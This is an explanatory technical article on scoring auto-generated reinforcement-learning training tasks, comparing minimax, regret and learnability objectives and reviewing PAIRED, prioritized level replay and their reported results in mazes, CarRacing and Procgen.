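# Regret and learnability objectives for generating training tasks that are neither impossible nor trivial

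## The task generator and its two failures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the learner, by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. It needs tasks to practise on, such as mazes for a simulated robot or mathematics problems for a language model, and people have usually designed these by hand. Hand design is slow, designers miss cases, and a learner that keeps improving runs out of tasks that challenge it. A task generator is a model or procedure that makes the tasks instead, ideally matching their difficulty to the learner's current ability.

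Such a generator needs a score that separates useful tasks from useless ones. The obvious scores fail because rewarding the generator when the learner fails favours tasks that nobody could solve, while rewarding it when the learner succeeds favours tasks the learner has already mastered, and neither kind teaches the learner anything. *D²Evo* (2026), a system in which one language model writes questions for another, includes a safeguard against drifting towards trivial or unsolvable questions. Researchers have proposed two better scores, regret and learnability. Regret is the best achievable result on a task minus the learner's result. Learnability is high for tasks that the learner solves on some attempts and fails on others.

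### The loop

In each round of training, the generator makes a task, the learner attempts it several times, and the generator receives a score based on those attempts. Training then updates the learner towards solving the task and the generator towards making tasks that score well. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a family of language-model systems in this form, calling the generator the Challenger and the learner the Solver. Other papers call the generator a teacher, an adversary, a proposer or a questioner. Some generators are fixed procedures, so only the learner is updated.

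*More* (2026) is a typical current example. Its generator proposes small programming puzzles, such as finding an input that makes a given function return a given output, and an automatic check discards any puzzle that does not run reliably. The learner that answers the puzzles, usually called the solver, then makes eight independent attempts at each one. The fraction that succeed estimates the pass rate, p. The generator receives a reward of 1 − p if at least one attempt succeeded, and zero if all eight failed.

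Earlier research worked with simulators. A maze simulator leaves some settings open, such as the positions of the walls, the agent's start and the goal. Fixing all the settings produces a level, which is one concrete maze. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name unsupervised environment design for the problem of choosing those settings automatically so that the levels suit the learner's current ability. In the paper's mazes, the generator places the agent first, then the goal, then one block at a time. The learner's result on a level is its return, the sum of the rewards r_t it collects at each step t, each multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so early reward counts more than late reward.

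When the learner is a language model, the training method is often group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and rewards each. It then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

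Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent and give its probability as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of answers in the group. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured pass rates, so the computing spent on those groups would produce no learning.

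### Random levels and worst-case levels

The simplest generator, domain randomisation, draws every setting at random and takes no account of the learner. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They hoped that with enough variety the real world would look like one more variation. The trained detector located real objects to within 1.5 cm.

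Random settings work less well where a task needs structure. Blocks scattered over a grid seldom line up into walls, so a learner trained on them rarely meets anything like a maze. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for a robot arm at a table in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*. Random positions on the table are unlikely to include a goal as interesting as an object held in the air. The mix of levels also stays the same as the learner improves, so more and more of them become trivial. This is because domain randomisation amounts to giving every level the same constant score, as formulated in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022).

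The other older choice is the minimax generator, whose reward is the negative of the learner's return. A learner trained against the worst case should hold up in bad conditions. But the generator can minimize the return by making the goal unreachable, and the minimax generator of Dennis and colleagues built mazes like this. The longest routes its learners could solve stayed about as short as those of learners trained on random mazes. Using populations of generators and learners did not help. In a hand-designed test labyrinth, the minimax learners succeeded in 10% of trials and the randomly trained ones in none. In a second hand-designed maze, neither group succeeded in any trial.

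In a starker case from the same paper, the generator applies extra twisting forces to the joints of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. For the first 300 rounds, Dennis and colleagues capped those forces, raising the cap from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it. They then removed the cap, and the minimax generator drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

Optimising for the worst case can also favour the wrong behaviour even when no task is impossible. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two environments and two policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The first policy scores 0 in both environments, while the second scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. A learner that maximises its worst score must choose the first policy, because its worst score is 0 and the second policy's is −1.

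Minimax generators have reappeared in work on language models. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a single model acts as both Challenger and Solver, and the Challenger's objective is to minimise the Solver's reward. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains models to answer questions with a search tool, and rewards the question writer with 1 minus the solver's average success rate. By itself, this formula gives the maximum reward for a question that has no answer or whose recorded answer is wrong, which is the equivalent of a sealed-off goal.

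### Two early guards

Some designers saw the problem early and set limits on difficulty by hand. The best-known case is *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019). A two-legged walker crosses a two-dimensional obstacle course, and the generator makes new courses by altering old ones, for example by widening a gap, raising a stump or roughening the ground. A new course can enter the pool only if a walker's return on it is between 50 and 300. A course counts as solved only if the walker reaches the far end with a return of at least 230. When too many courses qualify for the pool, POET admits those with the lowest returns first, so within the 50–300 range it still favours courses where walkers do badly.

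Wang and colleagues also trained walkers from scratch on each of three courses that POET had produced and solved, all far too hard for a beginner. The best of five runs scored 17.9 on the first course, 39.6 on the second and 13.6 on the third. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the obstacle, because a fall carried a 100-point penalty.

The band worked, but its limits of 50 and 300 are specific to one walker and one reward formula, so anyone using a different simulator has to find new ones. Dennis and colleagues add that POET wastes much computation generating and testing courses that it then discards. A return is also weak evidence that a course has a solution, because the walker earns reward for distance and could still get a return within the band on a course with an impassable gap near its end.

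Asymmetric self-play gets much better evidence. In the version of Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, an agent named Alice sets a task by doing it. Alice acts for a while and stops, and a second agent, Bob, must either repeat what Alice did from the same starting point or undo it. Where Bob has to repeat, Alice's own moves are a solution. Bob loses reward for every step he takes. Alice earns Bob's time minus Alice's own, or zero if that is negative:

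R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here γ is only a scaling factor. When Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. With a limit of 80 steps, if Bob fails a task that took Alice 10 steps, her reward before scaling is (80 − 10) − 10 = 60. If the task took her 30 steps, the reward is only 20. Alice therefore does best by setting the simplest task that Bob cannot complete.

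Plappert and colleagues used a simpler reward for their robot arm. Alice gets 5 if Bob fails and 0 if he succeeds, with small adjustments for valid and invalid goals. This is again the minimax reward, but it doesn't lead to impossible goals here because Alice has already reached every goal she sets. Her recorded moves also serve as a demonstration for Bob to imitate after he fails.

The method of Sukhbaatar and colleagues produces only a narrow range of tasks. It works only where the agents can reset the environment or reverse what they have done in it. Alice also gets no reward for variety, and in a simulated swimming task she ended up mostly teaching Bob to move in one direction. Above all, Alice can set only tasks that arise from acting inside an existing environment, so the method doesn't cover generators that build the environment itself, such as a maze.

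### Four tasks

Regret and learnability can be compared on four example tasks, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Task A is impossible. The learner solves task B on one attempt in fifty, task C half the time, and task D almost always. Regret on A is zero because the best achievable score is also zero. On the other tasks the best achievable score is 1, so regret is 1 − p, where p is the learner's success rate. Learnability is p(1 − p).

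| Task | Pass rate p | Minimax score 1 − p | True regret | Learnability p(1 − p) | Chance that a GRPO group of eight is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| B: almost never solved | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 85% |
| C: solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| D: nearly mastered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66% |

The minimax score picks A, regret picks B, and learnability picks C. A generator paid for the learner's successes would pick D.

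Everyone can agree that A is a waste, but there is real disagreement over whether B or C is the better choice. The case for B is that the learner still has almost everything to gain there and will keep failing at B if it never practises it, which matters a great deal to someone who wants an agent without bad weaknesses. The case for C is that the learner can make progress on it now. With eight attempts per question, a GRPO learner learns nothing from B about 85% of the time, and almost always learns something from C. Learnability even ranks D above B.

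How much this counts against B depends on the training method. With 64 answers per question, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, the chance of a silent group on B falls to about 27%, but generating the answers takes eight times as much compute. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a remedy that needs less compute. It gives every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group, so a group of eight failures still changes the model.

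Regret also has a practical problem. Its column in the table differs from the minimax column only at task A, so its advantage depends entirely on knowing which tasks have solutions. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested this on a simulated robot that had to find its way past obstacles. Ranking levels by 1 − p worked well when they drew only from levels they knew to be solvable. Without this restriction, the same ranking performed poorly because it put the unsolvable levels first.

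A few attempts cannot reliably show whether a task is solvable. Eight attempts at B all fail 85% of the time, which makes B indistinguishable from A. The rule in *More* gives a reward of 1 − p, or zero if every attempt fails. This matches true regret on all four tasks if the pass rates are exact, but with eight attempts the average reward is 0.13 for B and 0.50 for C, so in practice the rule favours C. To find B, a generator needs some other sign that a solution exists. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues proposed, looks for that sign in a second agent's results on the same level.

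## Regret measured with a second agent: PAIRED

Computing regret on a level requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown because finding it would mean training an agent to perfection on every level the generator makes. Dennis and colleagues' method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), substitutes the return of a second agent that plays the same level. If that agent reaches the goal, the level has a solution, and the learner could have done at least as well.

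### The algorithm

PAIRED trains three neural networks at once, all starting from random weights. The protagonist is the learner, the agent the designer actually wants. The antagonist is a second agent with the same architecture, and the generator builds the levels. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at it.
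3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret from their returns.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimate as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and a reinforcement learning update follows for each network.

The estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

estimated regret = max(antagonist's returns) − mean(protagonist's returns)

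True regret is the difference between the best possible return and the protagonist's average return. The antagonist's best return over several attempts is closer to the best possible return than its average would be. Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best return also made the generator's reward less noisy. In their maze experiments, they set negative regret estimates to zero.

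The antagonist and the generator share a goal because both are rewarded for higher regret. Using regret as the reward changes little for the two agents, though, because each can affect only its own return and so does best by playing the level well. Dennis and colleagues tried training the agents on the ordinary maze reward instead, while still rewarding the generator with regret, and the agents learned to solve more complex mazes. They attribute this to regret being a noisy reward for an agent, since it depends on the other agent's results, which the agent can neither see nor control. They trained the agents on the ordinary reward when measuring how complex the mazes became, and on regret for the tests on unfamiliar mazes.

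### Impossible levels and easy levels

If the generator makes the goal unreachable, both agents score zero, so the estimated regret is zero. The estimate is also zero for a maze that both agents always solve equally fast. The generator therefore gets a reward only for mazes where the antagonist does better than the protagonist.

Many levels fit that description, and a bonus for speed decides among them. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, an agent that reaches the goal at step M of a possible T earns

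R = 1 − 0.9 · M/T

and an agent that never reaches it earns zero. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the protagonist fails on two mazes. The antagonist solves one in 25 steps, for a reward of 0.91, and the other in 200 steps, for 0.28. The generator therefore earns more than three times as much for the short maze. Once the protagonist has learned to solve short mazes, the estimate on them falls, and the generator has to build longer ones to keep earning. Without any reward for speed, both mazes would pay 1 and nothing would favour the easier one.

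This argument relies on the assumption that the protagonist can soon learn any level the antagonist finds easy. Ignoring impossible levels in this way also has a drawback, because a solvable maze that the antagonist has not solved scores zero too.

### What the theorems promise

Dennis and colleagues proved two main results. The first, Theorem 1, gives conditions under which the minimax regret policy, the policy whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible, succeeds on every level where success is possible. Every outcome must be either a success, with a return between S_min and S_max, or a failure, with a return between F_min and F_max. The gap between the lowest success return and the highest failure return, S_min − F_max, must be larger than the spread of returns within either class. There must also be a single policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible.

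The proof starts with a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. Its regret is at most the spread among successes on a solvable level, and at most the spread among failures on an impossible one. Both spreads are smaller than the gap between successes and failures, so its largest regret is too. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has regret there at least as large as the gap, so it cannot be the minimax regret policy.

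Training on random levels carries no such guarantee. In an example from the paper, a score of 75 or more counts as a success. One policy scores 75 in each of five environments. Five other policies each score 100 in four of the environments and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. These five average 80, so a learner that maximises its average return will prefer one of them, even though it fails in one environment. Minimax regret selects the first policy, because its regret is never above 25, while each of the others has a regret of 100 where it fails.

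The maze reward above breaks the condition on the gap, because successes earn anything from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. If the best possible return on a long maze is 0.2, an agent that gives up there has a regret of 0.2, and it could have a higher regret from taking a slow route through a short maze. So a minimax regret policy might neglect long mazes. Leaving discounting aside, the theorem would cover this reward if the 0.9 in the formula were below 0.5.

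By Theorem 2, the protagonist in PAIRED plays a minimax regret policy if two assumptions hold. The first is that the three networks have reached a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could earn more by changing its own behaviour alone. The second is that the antagonist and the generator could not earn more by changing together. The proof treats the antagonist and the generator as a single player, which makes the game a two-player zero-sum game, so the standard minimax theorem applies.

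An extreme case shows why the second assumption is needed. If the generator builds only sealed mazes and the two agents never move, every reward is zero. The generator would gain nothing by opening a maze, because the antagonist would stand still in it. The antagonist would gain nothing by learning to walk, because every maze is sealed. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist has learned nothing, and the generator and the antagonist could escape it only by changing at the same time.

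Something similar may have happened in one design that Dennis and colleagues tested, in which the generator went through the grid cell by cell and chose whether to put the agent, the goal, a block or nothing in each. The mazes that protagonists solved under this design had shortest routes averaging about 2 steps, against about 15 under the design the paper adopted. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, so that the agents cannot learn and the generator gets no regret signal. They advise making sure that even random choices by the generator can produce solvable levels.

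The PAIRED paper also proves a weaker result that holds whether or not the antagonist and the generator coordinate. At any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, since it could otherwise gain by copying the antagonist. The value of this guarantee depends entirely on how good the antagonist is, and in the sealed mazes the protagonist matches an antagonist that never moves.

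Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium, and Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED probably won't. PAIRED's analysis assumes a finite list of deterministic policies, but in practice both sides are neural networks whose behaviour is partly random, and there is no general guarantee that they will settle. Monette and colleagues proposed replacing the network that builds levels with a probability distribution over a fixed set of levels, plus a term that keeps the distribution spread out. They proved that this version converges to a point where neither side can improve much by small steps. This is a weaker result than convergence to a full equilibrium, and they relaxed some of the proof's assumptions in their experiments to get better results.

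### Two equally good agents

The best-minus-average formula has a side effect that a short calculation brings out. The calculation is not in the paper. Take a level where success earns 1 and failure 0, and suppose that both agents succeed with the same probability p. The true gap between them is zero. If the antagonist makes two attempts, its best result is 1 unless both fail, so the expected value of its best result is 1 − (1 − p)². The protagonist's expected average is p. The expected estimate is therefore

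1 − (1 − p)² − p = 2p − p² − p = p(1 − p)

which is exactly learnability. The generator earns most on levels that the agents solve half the time, even though neither agent is better than the other. Setting negative estimates to zero gives the same formula when each agent makes a single attempt, because the estimate is then 1 only if the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails.

More attempts by the antagonist bring the estimate closer to true regret. With K attempts, and without resetting negative values, the estimate averages 1 − (1 − p)^K − p. As K grows, this approaches 1 − p for any level the antagonist can solve, but slowly on hard levels. With eight attempts by an equally good antagonist, the estimate averages 0.13 on task B from the previous section, far below the true regret of 0.98. The reward rule in *More* gives the same average because it effectively compares a solver's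 best attempt with its own average.

So the second agent helps find levels like B only if it is better at them than the protagonist. When the two agents are equally good, PAIRED favours levels of medium difficulty, much as learnability does.

Dennis and colleagues also tested versions without a fixed antagonist. In Flexible PAIRED, two agents make one attempt each, and regret is estimated as the better result minus the average of the two. For equally good agents, the expected value of this estimate is again p(1 − p). Another version did the same with a larger population of agents. Both versions produced less complex mazes than the original, and their agents performed worse on the test mazes, though still better than agents from random or minimax training. Dennis and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of coordination between the generator and a fixed antagonist.

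### Results in mazes and on the hopper

The maze experiments used a grid with 169 cells inside its outer wall. An agent saw only a five-by-five patch of the grid and the direction it was facing. The generator had 50 turns to place blocks, but a maze could have fewer than 50 blocks because placing one on an occupied cell did nothing. Early mazes had few blocks and short routes, and the routes grew longer during training.

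Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes. They trained five learners with each method, using different random seeds, and gave each learner ten attempts at each maze. PAIRED learners succeeded in 40% of attempts in Labyrinth, a spiral, compared with 10% for minimax training and 0% for random levels. In Maze, which is full of dead ends, they succeeded in 18% of attempts, while learners trained with the two older methods never succeeded. Fifty attempts per maze is a modest sample, and with only five learners per method, one unusually good or bad training run could change a success rate by as much as 20 percentage points.

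In the one-legged hopper test, the PAIRED generator applied the same twisting forces to both agents. When the experimenters removed the cap on those forces, the PAIRED generator kept the task feasible, but the minimax generator did not. PAIRED's objective discouraged impossible tasks, because forces that no robot could withstand would have stopped the antagonist too. The robots trained with PAIRED also coped better when the experimenters changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground.

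Later experiments cast doubt on PAIRED's advantage over random levels. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that the random mazes in the original experiment had only 25 blocks, while the PAIRED generator could place 50. When both methods had 50, random training did better than PAIRED and solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps. With 25 blocks each, PAIRED averaged a return of 0.2 over eight test mazes and random training averaged 0.4, with ten runs of each. These runs lasted 250 million steps, whereas Dennis and colleagues had trained for 3 billion, so PAIRED might have caught up with more training. Each PAIRED run also took about 160 hours of computing, compared with 40 for random levels.

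PAIRED's advantage over minimax training is better supported. The PAIRED and minimax generators in the original experiment built mazes in the same way, and in the 25-block comparison the minimax learners' average return rounded to zero. The second agent seems to prevent impossible levels, but preventing them was not enough on its own to beat a good supply of random levels.

### Simple tracks that the learner could not drive

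PAIRED did much worse in CarRacing, where an agent steers a car around a closed track using a view from above. The generator chooses up to 12 points, which define the smooth curve that becomes the track. The agent earns reward for each new stretch of road and loses a little at every time step. Jiang and colleagues trained agents this way and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits.

The generator found tracks that were not hard but on which the antagonist happened to do better than the protagonist, and it kept making them. The protagonist learned habits that worked badly even on simple roads, so the antagonist stayed ahead and the generator kept earning reward while its tracks became simpler. By the end of training, the protagonists could no longer drive the ordinary tracks that come with CarRacing. Their average return on the Formula One circuits was 19, compared with 341 for agents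 trained on random tracks.

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues examined this breakdown more closely in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023). Track complexity dropped sharply after about 2 million training steps. After 5 million, the protagonist still could not drive plain round tracks that the antagonist drove easily, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

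*AI Finds A Way* describes PAIRED's behaviour as collusion, because the generator gains by helping the antagonist succeed.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) criticises the cooperation between the antagonist and the generator, but Theorem 2 requires them to maximise the protagonist's regret jointly. The regret estimate was not wrong either, because the protagonist's regret is high on a round track that the antagonist drives well and the protagonist cannot. The theory assumes that the protagonist will respond by learning to drive the track, but in CarRacing it did not learn to do so.

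### Repairs

Jiang and colleagues tried a partial remedy called REPAIRED. Each agent keeps a store of earlier levels on which its estimated regret was high, and it trains only on levels from that store. The agents still play the generator's new levels, but only to score them. This lets the mix of training levels change faster than the generator can learn. The average return on the Formula One circuits rose from 19 to 293, still below the 341 for training on random tracks. In the 25-block mazes, REPAIRED scored 0.4, the same as random training. Robust prioritized level replay, which keeps a similar store but fills it with random levels and needs no antagonist, reached 534 on the circuits and 0.6 in the mazes.

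Mediratta and colleagues kept the original design and looked for what was going wrong in training. The generator's learning problem is hard because it makes dozens of choices before it receives a single reward, and the two agents that determine the reward keep changing. In the mazes, its choices soon narrowed to a few designs, and it ended up building nearly empty grids. This narrowing is called entropy collapse, where entropy measures how random a policy's choices are.

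One of their remedies was an entropy bonus, which gives all three networks extra reward for varying their choices. Another was behavioural cloning, which penalises the protagonist when its choices differ from the antagonist's. In the two-way form, the antagonist also learns to imitate the protagonist. The table gives their average results on the 20 circuits and on 12 test mazes, after training on mazes with either 25 blocks or a random number from 0 to 60.

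| Method | CarRacing return | Mazes solved, 25 blocks | Mazes solved, 0–60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Best method without an antagonist | 531 | 64% | 61% |

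PAIRED's figure of 26 comes from the same circuit results for which Jiang and colleagues gave an average of 19. In the last row, the first two columns are for robust prioritized level replay. The third column is for ACCEL, which makes new levels by editing old ones.

The entropy bonus helped everywhere, and in CarRacing it accounts for most of the improvement. Dennis and colleagues had already used one for the generator in their tests on unfamiliar mazes, with a weight of 0.1. Jiang and colleagues set the weight to zero for PAIRED after trying values no higher than 0.01 in the mazes. Some of PAIRED's poor results in 2021 may reflect its settings.

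Cloning is less dependable. Two-way cloning with the bonus gave the best result in CarRacing, where the protagonist had fallen far behind the antagonist and so had something to copy. In the 25-block mazes, the two agents were about equally good, and adding two-way cloning to the bonus made the results worse. A designer with a new simulator would have to find the right combination by experiment. Mediratta and colleagues chose their settings using three of the 20 circuits and three of the 12 mazes used for the reported results, so those results may slightly overstate performance.

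To help separate the effect of the regret estimate from the difficulty of training a generator, they also kept the two agents and their estimate but replaced the learned generator with random edits to stored levels. In the mazes with 0 to 60 blocks, the share solved rose from 21% to 50%. In a further experiment with ten runs per method, a version with one-way cloning added solved 79%, against 75% for ACCEL. A score based on two agents can evidently support good training, and much of PAIRED's trouble seems to come from the network that builds the levels.

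*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned generators still tend to perform worse than methods that store and replay levels, even with entropy bonuses and cloning. The paper considers mazes where the agent must fetch a key to unlock a door, which are rare among random levels and may be the hardest to learn. In PAIRED, the generator earns a high reward for such a maze only if the antagonist can already use the key. Until then, it earns no more for building one than for building a maze with no way out.

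## Regret estimated from past play: prioritized level replay and ACCEL

An untrained task generator can produce levels at random, as domain randomisation does, while a separate procedure scores the levels, stores the highest-scoring ones and returns them to the learner for practice. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) introduced this approach. It needs only one learner and no antagonist, because the score compares what happened on a level with what the learner's own network had predicted.

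The method requires little of the simulator, which must be able to rebuild each level from an identifier, such as the random seed that produced it. The method doesn't use the positions of walls or obstacles.

### The original algorithm

Before each episode (one attempt at one level), the program randomly selects either a new level or a stored one to replay. Either way, the learner plays the level and trains on the experience, and the program records the time of the attempt and a new score for the level.

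The score relies on a value network, which trains alongside the policy and predicts V(s), the discounted return the learner will collect from situation s onwards. After each step t, the program compares the old prediction with the reward received plus the new prediction:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

This temporal-difference error is positive if the step went better than predicted and negative if it went worse. The program then adds up the errors from step t to the end of the episode, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step:

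A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. If γ and λ are both 1, A_t is the reward collected from step t onwards minus the prediction V(s_t). The original score is the average absolute value of A_t over the episode. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the learning algorithm in these experiments, already computes A_t, so the score adds almost no computation.

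Prediction errors should be largest on levels at the limit of the learner's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. They should be small on levels the learner has mastered, because the network correctly predicts success, and should shrink on levels so hard that the learner always fails, because the network learns to predict failure. Jiang and colleagues call this idea the Value Correction Hypothesis and state it for tasks where reward comes only with success.

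The program next turns the scores into probabilities. It ranks the stored levels by score and gives each a weight that depends only on its rank:

P_S(i) ∝ (1/rank_i)^(1/β)

A small β concentrates almost all the probability on the top few levels. A stored score also goes out of date as the learner changes, so a second distribution favours levels that have waited longest. If c is the current episode number and C_i the episode in which the learner last played level i, then

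P_C(i) ∝ c − C_i

and the final probability mixes the two:

P_replay = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C

Suppose three stored levels rank first, second and third by score, and the learner last played them 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago. With β = 1, the scores alone give them probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%, while waiting time alone gives 10%, 30% and 60%. With ρ = 0.3, the mixture is 41%, 28% and 31%, so the lowest-scoring level becomes more likely to be replayed than the middle one because its score is the oldest.

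The settings that worked best on Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, favored the top-ranked level far more strongly. β was 0.1, which gives that level 99.9% of the score-based probability, though it may not stay on top for long because every replay updates its score. The staleness weight ρ was also 0.1. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) reports that sampling by score alone or by waiting time alone did considerably worse than choosing levels uniformly at random. Sampling by score alone may have done poorly because a level that once scored low might never be replayed, however much the learner had improved since.

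### Results on Procgen

Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 games for 25 million steps and tested them on levels they had never seen. The chance of a replay rose as the agent saw more of the 200 levels. Averaged over the games, with ten runs of each method, agents trained with replay scored 128% as much as agents trained on uniformly sampled levels. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 games. Combining replay with UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the game images during training, raised the figure to 176%, compared with 130% for UCB-DrAC alone.

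BigFish accounts for about 12 of the 28 percentage points in the average gain, because replay nearly tripled the score in that game, from 3.7 to 10.9. Over the other 15 games, the average gain is about 17%.

A test in grid mazes bears more directly on the hypothesis. The experimenters knew how hard each level was, for example from the number of rooms the agent had to cross, but did not give the replay procedure this information. As training went on, the procedure gave increasing weight to the harder levels. In one set of mazes with obstructed paths, agents trained with replay reached an average return of 0.85, against 0.53 for uniform sampling. In a harder set, the procedure found no useful order for roughly the first 4,000 updates. Once it did, agents trained with it on 6,000 levels outperformed agents that could draw on all of the roughly 4 billion available.

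### Training only on replayed levels

In the original prioritized level replay, the learner trains on every new random level it plays as well as on replayed levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, by Jiang and colleagues, introduced robust prioritized level replay, in which the learner plays new levels only so that the program can score them and trains only when it replays a stored level. If half of all episodes are replays, it trains on half as much experience as in the original method.

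The argument for discarding data comes from game theory. Suppose that two teachers choose the training levels, one always picking the levels with the highest regret and the other picking at random. Let q be the share of training episodes that come from the regret-maximising teacher, and let all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. Jiang and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium the learner's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most

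2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q)

If the learner trains only on levels chosen for their regret, q is 1, the excess is zero, and the learner plays a minimax regret policy. The paper's formula uses p instead of q, but its text recommends setting p to 0. In the formula, that would mean training only on random levels and would make the bound as weak as possible, so p in the text must mean the share of random levels. Jiang's 2023 thesis repeats both passages.

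The bound is loose. If returns lie between 0 and 1, it allows an excess of 1 at q = 0.5, which is no restriction because regret cannot exceed 1. At q = 0.95, it allows an excess of 0.1.

Training on random levels can still do harm. One example in the paper has two demanding levels and many ordinary ones, with returns between 0 and 1. Each demanding level has a specialist policy that earns 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Each also has a compromise policy that earns slightly over 0.5 there, 0 on the other demanding level, and slightly over 0.25 on every ordinary level. The learner minimises its largest regret by switching at random between the two specialists, which leaves a regret of 0.5 on each demanding level. But if half of its training comes from random levels, the compromise policies have a slightly higher average return than the specialists, and a learner that switches between them has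 a regret of about 0.75 on each demanding level.

The theorem assumes that the replayed levels have the highest regret of all possible levels. In practice, the store holds a few thousand randomly generated levels, and the program can only estimate their regret. As with PAIRED, nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium.

### Two estimates of regret

The original score is a poor estimate of regret because it treats better-than-expected and worse-than-expected results alike. Jiang and colleagues point out that the score can favour policies whose results vary widely, and they propose two replacements.

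Positive value loss keeps only the good surprises. For an episode of T steps, it is

(1/T) Σ_t max(A_t, 0)

If the learner did better from step t than the network predicted, A_t is positive and adds to the score; otherwise the term is zero. The idea is that a better-than-expected attempt gives some indication of what is achievable on the level, while the network's prediction reflects what the learner usually achieves.

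Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, uses the learner's record on the level instead:

(1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

R_max is the highest return the learner has achieved on that level, and V(s_t) is the current prediction at step t. When reward arrives throughout an episode, as in driving, Jiang and colleagues define the score as R_max − V(s_0), using only the prediction at the start.

Suppose the learner reaches the goal in a three-step episode and receives a reward of 0.8 at the end. Its best earlier return on the level was 0.9, and γ and λ are both 1.

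| Step | Prediction V(s_t) | Reward | δ_t | A_t | max(A_t, 0) | R_max − V(s_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The positive value loss is 0.27 and the MaxMC score is 0.33. The original score, which ignores the sign of A_t, would be 0.30. If the best possible return is 0.9 and the learner usually earns 0.3, as the network predicts at the start, its true regret is 0.6. The positive value loss and MaxMC score are both lower because they average over the whole episode, and the network's predictions rise as the goal gets closer. This averaging can also change the order of the levels' scores, which is all that matters for ranking them.

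Now suppose the learner makes the same predictions but runs out of time at the last step and earns nothing. Every A_t is negative, so the positive value loss drops to zero. The original score rises to 0.57. MaxMC stays at 0.33 because the learner's best return on the level has not changed. Under positive value loss, one unlucky attempt can therefore push a useful level to the bottom of the ranking, and only the staleness term will raise it again.

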